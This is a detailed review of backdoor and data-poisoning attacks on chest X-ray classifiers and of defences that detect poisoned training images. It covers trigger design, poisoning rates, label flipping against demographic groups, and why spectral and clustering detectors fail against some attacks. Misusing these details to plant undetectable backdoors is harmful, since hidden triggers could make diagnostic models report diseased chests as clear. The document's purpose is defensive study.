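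Researchers can check labels more reliably when the radiology reports are public. The CheXpert labeler is open source, so anyone with access to the MIMIC-CXR reports can rerun it and compare the output with the label file they received. A mismatch may mean that a label was altered. The check works even if some labels are medically wrong, because the labeler should make the same mistakes again. It would miss clean-label poisoning, which leaves the labels unchanged, and differences between software versions could cause false alarms. Stanford has since released de-identified reports for CheXpert too. The NIH has not released its reports, according to the documentation reproduced in *NIH Chest X-ray Dataset of 14 Common Thorax Disease Categories*, so outsiders cannot run this check on ChestX-ray14.

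A developer can also compare images against a small set that radiologists have labeled. Google Cloud offers such labels for four kinds of finding on 4,374 NIH images, and for all 14 findings on 810 images. Three radiologists labeled CheXpert's public validation set, but its 234 images include only eight with pneumonia and none with a fracture. A defender who uses it as a clean set therefore has almost no positive examples for checking those two findings.

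### What happens when people copy a dataset?

Many developers download copies of datasets from sites such as Kaggle or Hugging Face instead of from the original publisher. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found an undocumented copy of MIMIC-CXR on Hugging Face, although users of that dataset agree not to share it. They also counted 640 datasets on Kaggle related to one set of skin images. These totalled 2.35 TB, while the official set takes up 38 GB. Some popular copies, with about 13,000 downloads, had no stated source or licence.

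Copies of public chest X-ray datasets often include only the images and disease labels. Without patient identifiers, a developer may put images of one patient in both the training and the test set, which makes the classifier look better than it is. Without ages and sexes, nobody can check whether an attack targets one demographic group. Missing scanner and hospital details also make it harder to find shortcuts the classifier has learned.

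A dataset's documentation can become inaccurate when someone modifies the files. One third-party copy, *NIH Chest X-ray Dataset (Resized to 224x224)*, still has the original description, which gives the image size as 1,024 × 1,024.

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one pixel changes the code, so a checksum can show whether a copy is exact. PhysioNet, the site that hosts MIMIC-CXR, normally publishes checksums with its datasets. Neither Wang and colleagues' paper nor Garbin and colleagues' detailed description of CheXpert gives any. File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent check downloads automatically, but only against the files the uploader shared, and the uploader may not be the original publisher.

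A checksum of the original files also cannot verify images that someone has legitimately converted. To make MIMIC-CXR-JPG, Johnson and colleagues changed every one of the hospital's files by rescaling the brightness, increasing the contrast and applying compression that discards some detail. A developer with a resized copy would have to download the official images, resize them in the same way and compare the pixels. Even a perfect match shows only that nobody altered the images after publication.

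### What can a 28 × 28 pixel radiograph show?

PneumoniaMNIST is part of MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical datasets, and its standard images are 28 × 28 pixels. Researchers can train a classifier on them in minutes and repeat an experiment many times, so they are useful for first testing whether a visible patch and altered labels can plant a backdoor, or whether a detector works at all.

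Shrinking a 1,024 × 1,024 radiograph to this size merges about 1,340 pixels into each new one, which can erase a small nodule, the thin edge of a pneumothorax or a small trigger. If an attacker puts a white 4 × 4 square on a black area of the large image and the software averages the pixels, the corresponding pixel in the small image brightens by only about 3 on a scale of 255. Conversely, the 3 × 3 patch in Tamang's experiment would cover about 110 × 110 pixels of the large image, which a radiologist could hardly overlook.

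An experiment on 28 × 28 pixel MedMNIST images provides little evidence about subtle triggers, or about how well a detector would find a small patch in a full-size radiograph. MedMNIST also leaves out patients' ages and sexes, so it cannot be used to study attacks on demographic groups.

### When the publisher plants the backdoor

The owner of a public dataset could also plant a backdoor in it. In *X-Mark*, Kulkarni, Guo and Huang (2026) propose using one as a watermark, which would let the owner prove that a company trained a commercial model on images released only for research. They tested the idea on CheXpert images, with "No Finding" as the target label.

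The owner first trains a network to add a faint watermark to radiographs. The watermark is concentrated in the chest, differs for each image and changes no pixel by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255. The owner adds it to some of the "No Finding" images, leaves their labels unchanged and publishes the dataset. To test a suspect model, the owner submits radiographs that show disease, each with and without the watermark. If the watermark makes "No Finding" much more probable, the model probably learned from the watermarked data.

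In the experiment, models trained on marked data classified every watermarked test image as "No Finding", and their accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. With 100 test radiographs, the watermark shifted the probability of "No Finding" by 0.84 on average. Neither retraining the final layer on clean images nor removing parts of the network eliminated the effect. It held when Kulkarni, Guo and Huang trained on images as small as 128 × 128 pixels but weakened at 64 × 64 and 32 × 32, so the test might miss a model trained on a shrunken copy of the dataset.

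The watermark also shifted the probability by 0.26 in a model trained without marked data. This shift was too small to count as proof of misuse under the test's rules, but it means some of the apparent success is not due to the backdoor. The watermark seemed to work even when almost none of the training images carried it, which the researchers attribute to the sensitivity of ordinary models.

Such a watermark has a harmless purpose, but it teaches a model to report diseased chests as clear. Honest researchers who train on the published data would have this backdoor in their models, and anyone who obtained the network that makes the marks could use it to hide findings. A detector that finds the backdoor cannot distinguish an owner's watermark from an attack. The developer would have to ask the dataset's publisher, and could do so only if they knew where the data came from.

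## What have poisoning experiments on chest X-ray classifiers shown?

X-Mark is one of a few experiments in which researchers poisoned chest radiographs and measured the effect. Nwadike and colleagues ran one of the earliest, when most backdoor research still used everyday photographs or simple test datasets. They put a small square of black pixels on 40% of their NIH training images, gave those images the attacker's labels, and trained DenseNet-121 on the result without interfering with the training process. They repeated the training with four random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training images.

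With a 3 × 3 square as the trigger, the network's AUROC on triggered images was 1.00, measured against the attacker's labels. Its AUROC on clean images was about 0.85, so the backdoored network classified ordinary radiographs about as well as an unpoisoned one. Seelaboyina and Khan's average for an unpoisoned DenseNet-121 was 0.81, although the two experiments differ too much for a close comparison.

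### Measuring a backdoor when images have several labels

An attacker may want to change one finding on a radiograph that truly shows others, so a tester has to decide which labels count as correct. Nwadike and colleagues calculated the AUROC in three ways and gave each a two-letter name. The first letter stands for the images and the second for the labels, with N for normal and T for triggered.

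| Measure | Test images | Labels counted as correct | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC-NN | Clean | True labels | High |
| AUROC-TT | Triggered | Attacker's labels | High |
| AUROC-TN | Triggered | True labels | Low |

AUROC-TN measures the harm to diagnosis. If the trigger did not affect the network's output, AUROC-TN would be about the same as AUROC-NN, because the trigger's nine black pixels cover almost none of the chest.

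All three measures depend only on how the scores rank, but a hospital usually acts when a score passes a threshold. Nwadike and colleagues therefore also reported the attack success rate (ASR), counting an attack as successful only if the score for the target finding was above 0.6 or, in a second version, above 0.9.

At the 0.6 threshold, the clean control had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.574. Suppose a backdoored network had an ASR of 0.80 at the same threshold. About 57 of every 100 images would have counted as successes without a backdoor, so the trigger would account for only about 23 of the remaining 43. A threshold of 0.9 should produce fewer accidental successes, but measuring how many requires a control at that threshold.

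The main weakness of Nwadike and colleagues' experiment is its 40% poisoning rate, which is more than a thousand times the rate in the pneumonia scenario that Abtahi and colleagues constructed. At 40%, a reviewer who rechecked the labels of five random training images would have a 92% chance of picking at least one poisoned image. The experiment showed that a tiny trigger can work in a multi-label classifier, but it did not show that a realistic insider could plant one.

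They also reported results from the best and worst epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The figures of 1.00 and 0.85 are therefore maximums, and if they came from different epochs, no single version of the network achieved both. A developer normally keeps the version that does best on clean validation images, and the backdoor may be weaker in that version.

### A backdoor in a published COVID-19 model

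Matsuo and Takemoto (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Deep Neural Network-Based System for COVID-19 Detection*, used a lower poisoning rate and attacked COVID-Net, an open-source network that classifies radiographs as normal, COVID-19 or other pneumonia. The version they chose had an accuracy of 94.3%.

In one experiment, researchers divided the COVIDx dataset in half, giving one half to a hypothetical attacker and the other to a hypothetical user who later adapts the attacker's model. The attacker added a nearly white 5 × 5 square near the lower right corner of 698 of the 6,978 training images (10%), changed their labels, and trained COVID-Net for another 50 epochs. The user then trained the backdoored model for 20 epochs on clean images from the other half.

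In three versions of the attack, every triggered image got the same target label. In the fourth, the attacker wanted any wrong answer and relabeled normal images as pneumonia, pneumonia as COVID-19, and COVID-19 as normal.

| Attacker's aim | Success rate | Accuracy on clean images | Success rate after clean retraining | Accuracy after clean retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal" | 99.3% | 88.7% | 80.7% | 91.3% |
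| "Pneumonia" | 99.3% | 78.7% | 60.0% | 96.0% |
| "COVID-19" | 100.0% | 87.3% | 73.3% | 90.7% |
| Any wrong answer | 86.7% | 91.3% | 11.3% | 86.7% |

The journal's table lists the last two figures in the bottom row in the opposite order, but the article's text gives that success rate as about 10%.

Matsuo and Takemoto describe the backdoored models as only slightly less accurate than the original. That is fair for some of them, but the model with "pneumonia" as its target lost more than 15 percentage points of accuracy, which any buyer who tested it would notice. They did not report the accuracy of COVID-Net retrained in the same way on unpoisoned images, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the poison. Each result is also based on only 150 test images.

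The success rates for the three target labels overstate the strength of the backdoors because 50 of the 150 images already belong to the target class. With a perfect classifier, a trigger that did nothing would have a 33% success rate. Even so, the backdoors clearly survived retraining. The 80.7% rate for "normal" after retraining corresponds to 121 images, of which at most 50 were truly normal, so at least 71 of the 100 other images were classified as normal. The same calculation gives at least 40 of 100 for "pneumonia" and at least 60 of 100 for "COVID-19".

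Retraining on clean data therefore weakens a simple backdoor but does not reliably remove it. In Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment, the trigger still caused errors after retraining but no longer forced one particular answer. COVID-Net kept the same three labels throughout, which probably helped the network keep the link between the trigger and one of them.

Retraining did remove the attack in which any wrong answer counts as a success. By Matsuo and Takemoto's formula, the retrained model got 11.3% of triggered images wrong, compared with 13.3% of clean images. This attack requires a more complicated rule, because the network has to recognise the true class and then give a different one.

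At the 10% poisoning rate, the share of poisoned images within the target label also depended heavily on which label the attacker chose. COVID-19 was rare in the attacker's half of the data, with 258 training images, so when the attacker relabeled the triggered images as COVID-19, about three quarters of the images with that label were poisoned. When the attacker relabeled them as "normal", the share was about 16%.

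### Do less visible triggers work?

A black or white square is a fairly easy trigger to find. *Poisoned Lung* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, compared a pixel patch with two subtler triggers on ChestX-ray14. One was a smooth geometric warp, which shifts parts of the image slightly, and the other changed the image's frequencies.

A frequency trigger changes the frequency content of an image. Low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness, such as the overall shape of the lungs, and high frequencies describe edges and fine texture. *FIBA*, an attack designed for medical images, mixes the low-frequency content of a second image into the radiograph, which spreads the trigger over the whole picture instead of overwriting a block of pixels. The attack can therefore also be used against programs that outline organs or tumours pixel by pixel, where a patch would destroy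 part of what the program has to outline.

The thesis found that an attacker could plant backdoors in chest X-ray models while overall performance stayed high. It also tested whether the models responded specifically to the trigger. ShrinkPad, a defence that resizes and pads each image, stopped only some of the attacks.

Kulkarni, Guo and Huang compared their X-Mark watermark with existing attacks on CheXpert, including patches and warps. They trained ResNet-18, which has fewer layers than DenseNet-121, on 224 × 224 pixel images, with a poisoning rate of 10% and "No Finding" as the target label.

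| Trigger | Labels of poisoned images | Success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 81.9% |
| Patch | Altered | 100% | 80.7% |
| Blended pattern | Altered | 97.3% | 83.2% |
| Warp | Altered | 16.8% | 82.5% |
| Patch, clean-label method | Unchanged | 100% | 80.7% |
| X-Mark | Unchanged | 100% | 84.9% |

The warp did badly because it was lost when the software shrank the images. A two-pixel shift in a radiograph 1,024 pixels wide becomes less than half a pixel at a width of 224. An attacker who could warp the images after resizing would avoid this, but the insider whom Nwadike and colleagues describe can only alter the original files and does not know how the developer will preprocess them. Experiments that add a subtle trigger after shrinking the images may therefore overstate what such an insider could achieve. The patch and the blended pattern survived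 the shrinking, but Kulkarni, Guo and Huang note that a fixed pattern has to be large to do so, which makes it easier to see.

The clean-label patch is more worrying because rechecking labels won't reveal it. Schwarzschild and colleagues' clean-label attacks on everyday photographs almost always failed under realistic conditions. Kulkarni, Guo and Huang suggest that chest radiographs are easier to poison because they all look alike, so a small added feature can become a shortcut. This is plausible, but the experiments also differ in poisoning rate (10% against at most 1%) and number of classes, and nobody has separated these effects.

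Three of the five poisoned models in the table were more accurate on clean images than the unpoisoned one, and the other two were about one percentage point less accurate. Poisoning is unlikely to improve a classifier, so a difference of a few points between training runs probably means little. A hospital could not detect any of these attacks by measuring accuracy on clean images.

Researchers have also planted backdoors to test tools that explain a classifier's answers. These tools highlight the parts of an image that influenced the result. It is often unclear which parts they should highlight for a real disease, but testers know where they planted a trigger. Nwadike and colleagues used highlighted maps to locate their trigger, and Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, turned the idea into a standard test on a COVID-19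 classifier. They used both fixed and varying triggers, because real artefacts and noise vary.

### Lower poisoning rates and larger images

Later experiments used much less poison than Nwadike and colleagues did. Tamang needed to poison only 1% of the training images, but the radiographs were just 28 × 28 pixels. Kulkarni, Guo and Huang tested the X-Mark watermark at poisoning rates from 10% down to 0.1% and reported complete success at 1%. At the 10% rate, it also worked on images of up to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and in all four networks they tried.

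These results are weaker evidence about ordinary backdoors than they appear, because X-Mark's watermark is partly an adversarial example, which can fool a model that has never seen poisoned data. X-Mark creates the watermark with a second network, the generator, which learns to change radiographs so that a classifier trained on clean data gives the wrong answer. The generator's loss falls when a diseased chest with the watermark gets a higher score for "No Finding".

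At very low poisoning rates, the success rate alone cannot show how much the poisoned images contributed. Measuring their contribution would also require the same watermark's success rate on an unpoisoned model, which Kulkarni, Guo and Huang do not report. Their comparison of probabilities in poisoned and unpoisoned models does show that the backdoor is real at the 10% poisoning rate.

To test the threat from an insider with a few hundred images, an experiment would need to combine a simple fixed trigger, a poisoning rate well below 1%, large radiographs and an unpoisoned control. Tamang's experiment lacks the large radiographs. The X-Mark experiments tested low rates and large images separately, and their trigger pattern partly works even without poisoning.

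### Poisoning the labels of one group of patients

An attacker who changes only labels adds no pattern to the images, so there is none to lose when the developer shrinks them. Kulkarni and colleagues ran experiments in which they changed pneumonia labels to "no finding" for one group of patients. The trigger was whatever the network could infer about age and sex from the radiograph. They attacked 17 groups (two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of these) and tested each at seven rates, changing from 0% to 100% of the group's pneumonia labels. They trained every model five times on different splits of the data.

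To compare groups, they fitted the curve

f(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α − νr))

where r is the share of the group's pneumonia labels that the attacker changed, and f represents how the group's miss rate compares with the overall rate. The slope ν is their vulnerability score. A positive score means the group falls further behind as the attacker changes more labels.

| Targeted group | Training images (average) | ν, DenseNet-121 | ν, ResNet-50 | ν, Inception-v3 |
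|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 10,436 | 3.59 | 4.31 | 5.48 |
| Female | 8,071 | 3.91 | 3.70 | 3.46 |
| Age 0–20 | 1,071 | 3.85 | 3.07 | 3.37 |
| Age 20–40 | 4,682 | 3.11 | 1.82 | 2.47 |
| Age 40–60 | 8,149 | 0.94 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| Age 60–80 | 4,380 | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.65 |

Patients over 80 are missing because the test set had only 50 images of them. In all three networks, the youngest patients were the most vulnerable age group, and those aged 40 to 60 were the least vulnerable. Male patients had a higher score than female patients in two of the networks, but a lower one in DenseNet-121.

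The score ν may measure how reliably the attack pushes a group below average. It probably doesn't measure how many more pneumonias the classifier misses, because the curve suits outcomes between 0 and 1, and a difference in miss rates can be negative. When the attack targeted female patients, the scores for the two sexes were exact opposites, 3.91 and −3.91, which is what the formula would produce if the researchers recorded only whether each group did worse than the overall figure. Kulkarni and colleagues also point out that patients over 80 had a low score despite a large difference in miss rates.

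An attacker also cannot target a group very precisely. When the target was female patients under 20, with 433 training images, their score was −0.18, while male patients of the same age scored 1.99. The network seems to have learned the patients' young age and largely ignored their sex.

For patients under 20, changing 75% of the pneumonia labels significantly raised the miss rate but did not significantly change the group's AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two young patients with pneumonia score 0.8 and 0.7, and two without it score 0.3 and 0.2. If an attack halves all four scores, the patients with pneumonia still rank first and the AUROC remains 1.0, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier now misses both cases. A developer who checks each group's AUROC, a measure many fairness reports use, could overlook the attack.

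Comparing miss rates between groups is a better check, but it can also fail. The classifier originally missed fewer pneumonias in patients under 20 than in patients overall. Changing half of the younger group's labels still left its miss rate about 4 percentage points below the overall rate, and changing three quarters raised it to about 5 points above. Neither gap was statistically significant. Kulkarni and colleagues infer that an attacker could change a share between these two, so that the group looks average although its care has become worse. To notice this, a defender would have to compare the group's miss rate with its rate under an earlier model trained on trusted labels.

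## Can poisoned images be found in the training set?

A rise in missed pneumonias can show that a classifier has a problem, but not which training images caused it. To find those images, a developer can examine the classifier's internal activations. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to a radiograph with pneumonia and changes its label to "normal". The backdoored network classifies both this image and a truly normal chest as "normal", but it responds to the trigger and signs of pneumonia in the first and to clear lungs in the second. The two images should therefore produce different activations.

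*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, November 2018) and *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, November 2018) each introduced a detection method that relies on this difference. In both methods, the developer first trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training image through it, records the activations at a late layer and examines the images of each label separately. Neither method needs a clean set. After removing the suspicious images, the developer trains a new network on the rest.

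Training a backdoored network on purpose makes the trigger easier to find. When Chen and colleagues sorted handwritten digits into poisoned and clean, they got only 58.6% right using the raw pixels, but 99.97% using the trained network's activations. A trigger predicts the target label very reliably, so the network learns to respond strongly to it, however few pixels it covers.

### Spectral signatures

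For each label, the method of Tran and colleagues has four steps:

1. Average the activations of all images with that label, and subtract this average from each image's activations.
2. Find the direction v in which the results vary most. This is usually a weighted mix of many activations.
3. Give each image the score s = ((a − ā) · v)², where a is its activations and ā is the average. The score is the squared distance from the average along v.
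4. Remove the images with the highest scores.

Suppose a network represents each image with only two activations, and eight images have the label "normal". Two of them are poisoned with a trigger that raises their second activation. The average activations of all eight are (10, 4).

| Image | Activations | Minus the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (9, 1) | (−1, −3) | 9 |
| Clean | (11, 1) | (1, −3) | 9 |
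| Clean | (9, 3) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Clean | (11, 3) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Clean | (8, 2) | (−2, −2) | 4 |
| Clean | (12, 2) | (2, −2) | 4 |
| Poisoned | (10, 9) | (0, 5) | 25 |
| Poisoned | (10, 11) | (0, 7) | 49 |

The squared differences from the average add up to 12 for the first activation and 102 for the second. The two activations are uncorrelated, so v points along the second activation, and the poisoned images get the highest scores.

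The defender still has to decide how many images to remove. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender thinks possible. In this example that would be three images, the two poisoned ones and one clean one. Because the defender does not know the target label, this many images must be removed from every label. In CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 photographs per label, guarding against 500 poisoned images means removing 750 images from each label, or 15%.

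Tran and colleagues also proved that the poisoned images will stand out if

d² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where d is the distance between the average clean and the average poisoned image, σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction, and ε is the contamination of the label, which must be below one half. In the example, d² is 64, σ² is 2 and ε is 0.25, so the condition holds (64 is more than 48). With 10% contamination, the two averages have to be about 8 standard deviations apart, and with 1% about 24. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also work with smaller gaps.

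Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one CIFAR-10 label. In 14 of the 16 attacks in their main results, ten or fewer poisoned images remained after the removal step. In the worst case 57 of 250 remained, but the attack then succeeded only 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. A detector can therefore defeat an attack without finding every poisoned image.

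### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues first compress each image's activations to about ten numbers, because distances between images are less informative with thousands of numbers. They then split the images with each label into two groups using k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each image to the nearer of two centres and moves each centre to the average of its images. In the example, the centres end up at (10, 2) and (10, 10), and the smaller group contains exactly the two poisoned images.

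K-means always produces two groups, even when every image is clean, so Chen and colleagues tried three ways of deciding whether a group is suspicious. One was to compare the groups' sizes. When they poisoned 15% of a label, the groups usually contained about 15% and 85% of its images, while most clean labels split more evenly. But two of the ten clean labels they examined split 30 to 70. Another was the silhouette score, which is high when images are much closer to their own group than to the other. For one category of traffic signs, the score was 0.09 whether or not the category was poisoned.

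The most reliable check Chen and colleagues tested was to train another network without the suspect group and use it to classify the images in that group. If it gave most of them a label different from the one in the dataset, they were probably poisoned. This identified the poisoned groups in all their tests but required extra training. In a chest X-ray dataset, accidental labeling errors could give the same result, so someone would have to look at the images. Chen and colleagues suggest averaging the images in a group to speed up this inspection. Averaging radiographs would blur the patients' anatomy but leave a patch in a fixed position visible.

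Both teams tested whether ordinary variety within a label would make their methods less accurate. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one label and still sorted at least 99.9% of the images correctly. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into "pets" and still removed nearly all the poisoned images. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that separating images that share a label does not help a network classify them. This may be less true of chest radiographs. A network that uses chest drains as a shortcut may represent pneumothorax images with drains quite differently from those without, and a detector could wrongly flag one of these groups as poisoned.

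### A test on small chest radiographs

Tamang tested both methods, separately and combined, on PneumoniaMNIST and CIFAR-10. He put a white 3 × 3 square near the bottom right corner of some images and changed their labels. On the chest radiographs, the target label was "normal", so the backdoor hid pneumonia. He poisoned 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of each training set and trained a small network five times at each rate with different random seeds, for 40 runs in total. The detectors had no access to the list of poisoned images.

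His version of activation clustering flags the smaller group only if it contains at most 35% of the label's images. The fused score is

g = ½r + ½f

where r is the image's spectral rank among images with the same label, from 0 to 1, and f is 1 if clustering flagged the image and 0 if not. An image with a rank of 0.9 gets 0.95 if flagged and 0.45 if not. Since flagged images never score below one half and unflagged images never score above it, clustering largely determines the result.

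| Dataset | Poisoning rate | ASR | Spectral AUROC | Clustering TPR | Fused AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 100.0% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0.0% | 0.545 |

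On the chest radiographs, clustering alone worked well. At the 10% poisoning rate, it missed zero to five of the 471 poisoned images in each run and flagged no clean ones. It worked even though one of the five classifiers correctly labeled only 46.8% of clean test images, which is worse than always answering "pneumonia".

Fusion always beat the spectral score alone on these images, but Tamang does not claim that it beats clustering. The AUROC of a yes-or-no flag is the average of its true-positive rate and the share of clean images it does not flag. For clustering at the 10% rate, that is (0.995 + 1) / 2 = 0.9975, slightly higher than the fused score's 0.996.

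The spectral method also did better than its falling AUROC suggests. Tamang ranks images within each label but then compares those ranks across both labels, so clean pneumonia images that rank high within their own label lower the AUROC. At the 10% rate, 471 of the 1,685 images labeled "normal" were poisoned. Even if these took the top 471 places, their ranks would range from about 0.72 to 1, and many clean pneumonia images would rank as high. The best possible AUROC is therefore about 0.900, and Tamang measured 0.894. The same calculation gives limits of 0.986 at 1% and 0.941 at 5%, almost exactly what he measured. The spectral method must therefore have put nearly all the poisoned images at the top of those labeled "normal".

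A stricter rule flags an image only if clustering flags it and its spectral rank is in the top 10% for its label. This rule has a similar limit. In one run at the 5% rate, it found 145 of 235 poisoned images, but the label "normal" had 1,449 images, so the rule could flag only about 145 of them.

### Why both methods failed on CIFAR-10

At the 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time, but clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any run. Half of the images with the target label were poisoned, and Tamang's program ignores groups larger than 35%. He thinks this size limit probably caused the failure, but he did not check whether k-means had separated the poisoned images before the program discarded the result.

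Tamang does not explain why the spectral method failed, but the scoring formula suggests a possible reason. In the example with eight images, the overall average is 2 away from the clean average and 6 away from the poisoned average, because there are three times as many clean images. If there were equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, the overall average would be 4 away from each group's average. Both groups would then get similar squared scores, and the AUROC would be close to 0.5. Tran and colleagues' proof excludes this case because it assumes that fewer than half of the images are poisoned.

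Raising the 35% limit might let clustering find labels with a larger share of poisoned images, but it would also cause more false alarms. For two of the clean labels in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the smaller group held 30% of the images, which Tamang's program would already flag. In five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, his program flagged 1,731 images in one run, 1,499 in another and none in the other three. It flagged no chest radiographs in the unpoisoned runs.

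Tamang's chest X-ray results show that detection can work under favourable conditions. He used 28 × 28 pixel images with only two classes and one conspicuous trigger, and his simulated attacker did not try to evade the detectors.

### Poisoned images that are harder to separate

Both methods can fail when clean images differ from one another more than they differ from the poisoned ones. Suppose the first activation varies five times as much across the six clean images in the example, perhaps because the patients' builds differ, and its values are 5, 15, 5, 15, 0 and 20. The squared differences add up to 300 for the first activation and still 102 for the second. The spectral method therefore scores images along the first activation, where both poisoned images are exactly average, so they score zero and the defender removes three clean images. K-means also splits the images by their first activation,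 putting three clean images in one group and the other three in a group with both poisoned ones.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found this problem in real networks and proposed a stronger spectral method in *SPECTRE*. Their trigger on CIFAR-10 was a single changed pixel. With 500 poisoned images, the original spectral method cut the attack's success rate from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate barely changed, from 89.0% to 88.0%. With 125, it rose from 62.7% to 83.4%, because the method removed clean images and left the poisoned ones, which then made up a larger share of the images with their label. Tran and colleagues had removed most of the poisoned images in attacks that used 250 of them, on the same dataset and with a similar network, so the outcome evidently depends on details such as the trigger.

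An attacker can also make poisoned images less alike by using several versions of a trigger, so that no single direction separates them all from the clean images. With three versions and 500 poisoned images, the attack still succeeded 97.0% of the time after spectral filtering. Clean-label poisoning is also difficult to detect, because the images really belong to the target label and lack the signs of another class that help expose a relabeled image. Hayase and colleagues found that the spectral method removed 0, 1 and 28 of the 125 poisoned images in three clean-label attacks.

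Clustering has similar trouble with subtle triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean activations are poorly separated when the trigger is a single pixel. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) notes that K-means works poorly when groups differ greatly in size, so it may fail when only a few images are poisoned. Guo, Tondi and Barni instead use an algorithm that finds dense regions and sets the number of groups automatically. To test a group, they calculate how its average activation differs from that of clean images with the same label, then add this difference to the activations of clean images from other classes. If the classifier then gives many of those images the group's label, the group is probably poisoned. The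 test requires a small set of clean images for every class.

SPECTRE accounts for natural variety by rescaling the activations so that clean images vary equally in every direction. In the altered example, the clean images have a standard deviation of about 7.1 in the first activation and 0.8 in the second. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation puts every clean image within 1.5 units of the clean average, while the poisoned images are about 8.6 and 11 units away. In practice, the defender does not know which images are clean, so SPECTRE estimates the clean average and spread with statistical methods that a small share of poisoned images cannot distort much.

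In Hayase and colleagues' tests, SPECTRE cut the success rate of every pixel attack to 0.2% or less, and it removed all the poisoned images in the three clean-label attacks. It also identified the target label in every attack that had worked more than a third of the time. But the defender still has to estimate how many images are poisoned, and SPECTRE needs many images per label to measure their spread. The tests had 5,000 clean images per label, whereas medical datasets often have far fewer for rare findings. *RPP* (2026) also reports that unequal class sizes make existing defences less accurate.

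A defence's success on one dataset is also weak evidence that it will work on another. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) tested defences against several attacks at once. Spectral signatures were among the most effective on CIFAR-10 but failed on a dataset of traffic signs.

### Would they work on full-size radiographs?

No published study appears to have tested spectral signatures, activation clustering or SPECTRE on full-size chest radiographs. The frequency attack FIBA was tested against existing defences on medical images, but Tamang notes that these were of skin lesions, kidney tumours and endoscopies. *BAPLe++* describes activation clustering as largely unexplored for medical foundation models, whose developers often have few labelled images and leave most of the model unchanged.

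Computing power is probably not the obstacle, because Tamang's program handled about 8,000 activations per image on CIFAR-10, and DenseNet-121 produces only 1,024 for a radiograph. A researcher could poison ChestX-ray14, train DenseNet-121 on it and apply all three methods.

A small trigger might still be detected, because detectors examine the network's response to the trigger rather than the trigger's size. A 3 × 3 square covers less than 0.02% of a 224 × 224 image, but Nwadike and colleagues' DenseNet-121 responded almost perfectly to a square of this size, so the trigger must have strongly affected the network's activations.

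Labeling errors may be a bigger problem. If software misses a pneumonia and labels the image "no findings", that image, like a poisoned one, may produce different activations from truly normal chests. The wrong labels in ChestX-ray14 could therefore hide poisoned images from a detector as well as from a human reviewer. PneumoniaMNIST is a much easier test because physicians labeled it. It also gives every image one label, while a radiograph in ChestX-ray14 with several findings would belong to several groups.

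## How does class imbalance change the risk and the detection?

At a poisoning rate of 10%, activation clustering worked on Tamang's chest radiographs (PneumoniaMNIST) but failed on CIFAR-10. One difference between the datasets is that about a quarter of the PneumoniaMNIST images had the target label before the attack, compared with a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images.

### From poisoning rate to contamination

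Suppose a training set has N images and a share q of them have the target label. An attacker puts a trigger on a share p of the images, all from other labels, and gives them the target label. That label now has qN + pN images, of which pN are poisoned, so N cancels out:

contamination = pN / (qN + pN) = p / (q + p)

In clean-label poisoning, the target label does not grow, so its contamination is p / q.

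In PneumoniaMNIST, 1,214 of the 4,708 images were "normal", so q was 25.8%. With p at 10%, the formula gives 27.9%, and Tamang counted 28.0%. In CIFAR-10, q was 10%, and both the formula and the count give 50%. The clustering program's 35% limit on the size of a suspicious group falls between the PneumoniaMNIST and CIFAR-10 results.

Contamination exceeds 35% when p is more than about 0.54q, which is a poisoning rate of 5.4% for CIFAR-10. At the 5% rate Tamang also tested, contamination was 33.3%, and clustering still found 96.0% of the poisoned images. If k-means separates poisoned from clean images accurately, adding fewer than 200 more poisoned images would have made the detector miss every poisoned image.

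### Rare and common targets in ChestX-ray14

Wang and colleagues' label counts for ChestX-ray14 show how much contamination depends on the attacker's choice of target class. They counted 227 images with a hernia, a figure that *HydraViT* (2023) and *Enhancing Network Initialization for Medical AI Models Using Large-Scale, Unlabeled Natural Images* (2023) also report.

| Target label | Images before the attack | Contamination, 50 poisoned | Contamination, 250 poisoned | Contamination, 500 poisoned |
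|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernia | 227 | 18.1% | 52.4% | 68.8% |
| Pneumonia | 1,353 | 3.6% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| Pneumothorax | 5,298 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| Effusion | 13,307 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| No findings | 60,412 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

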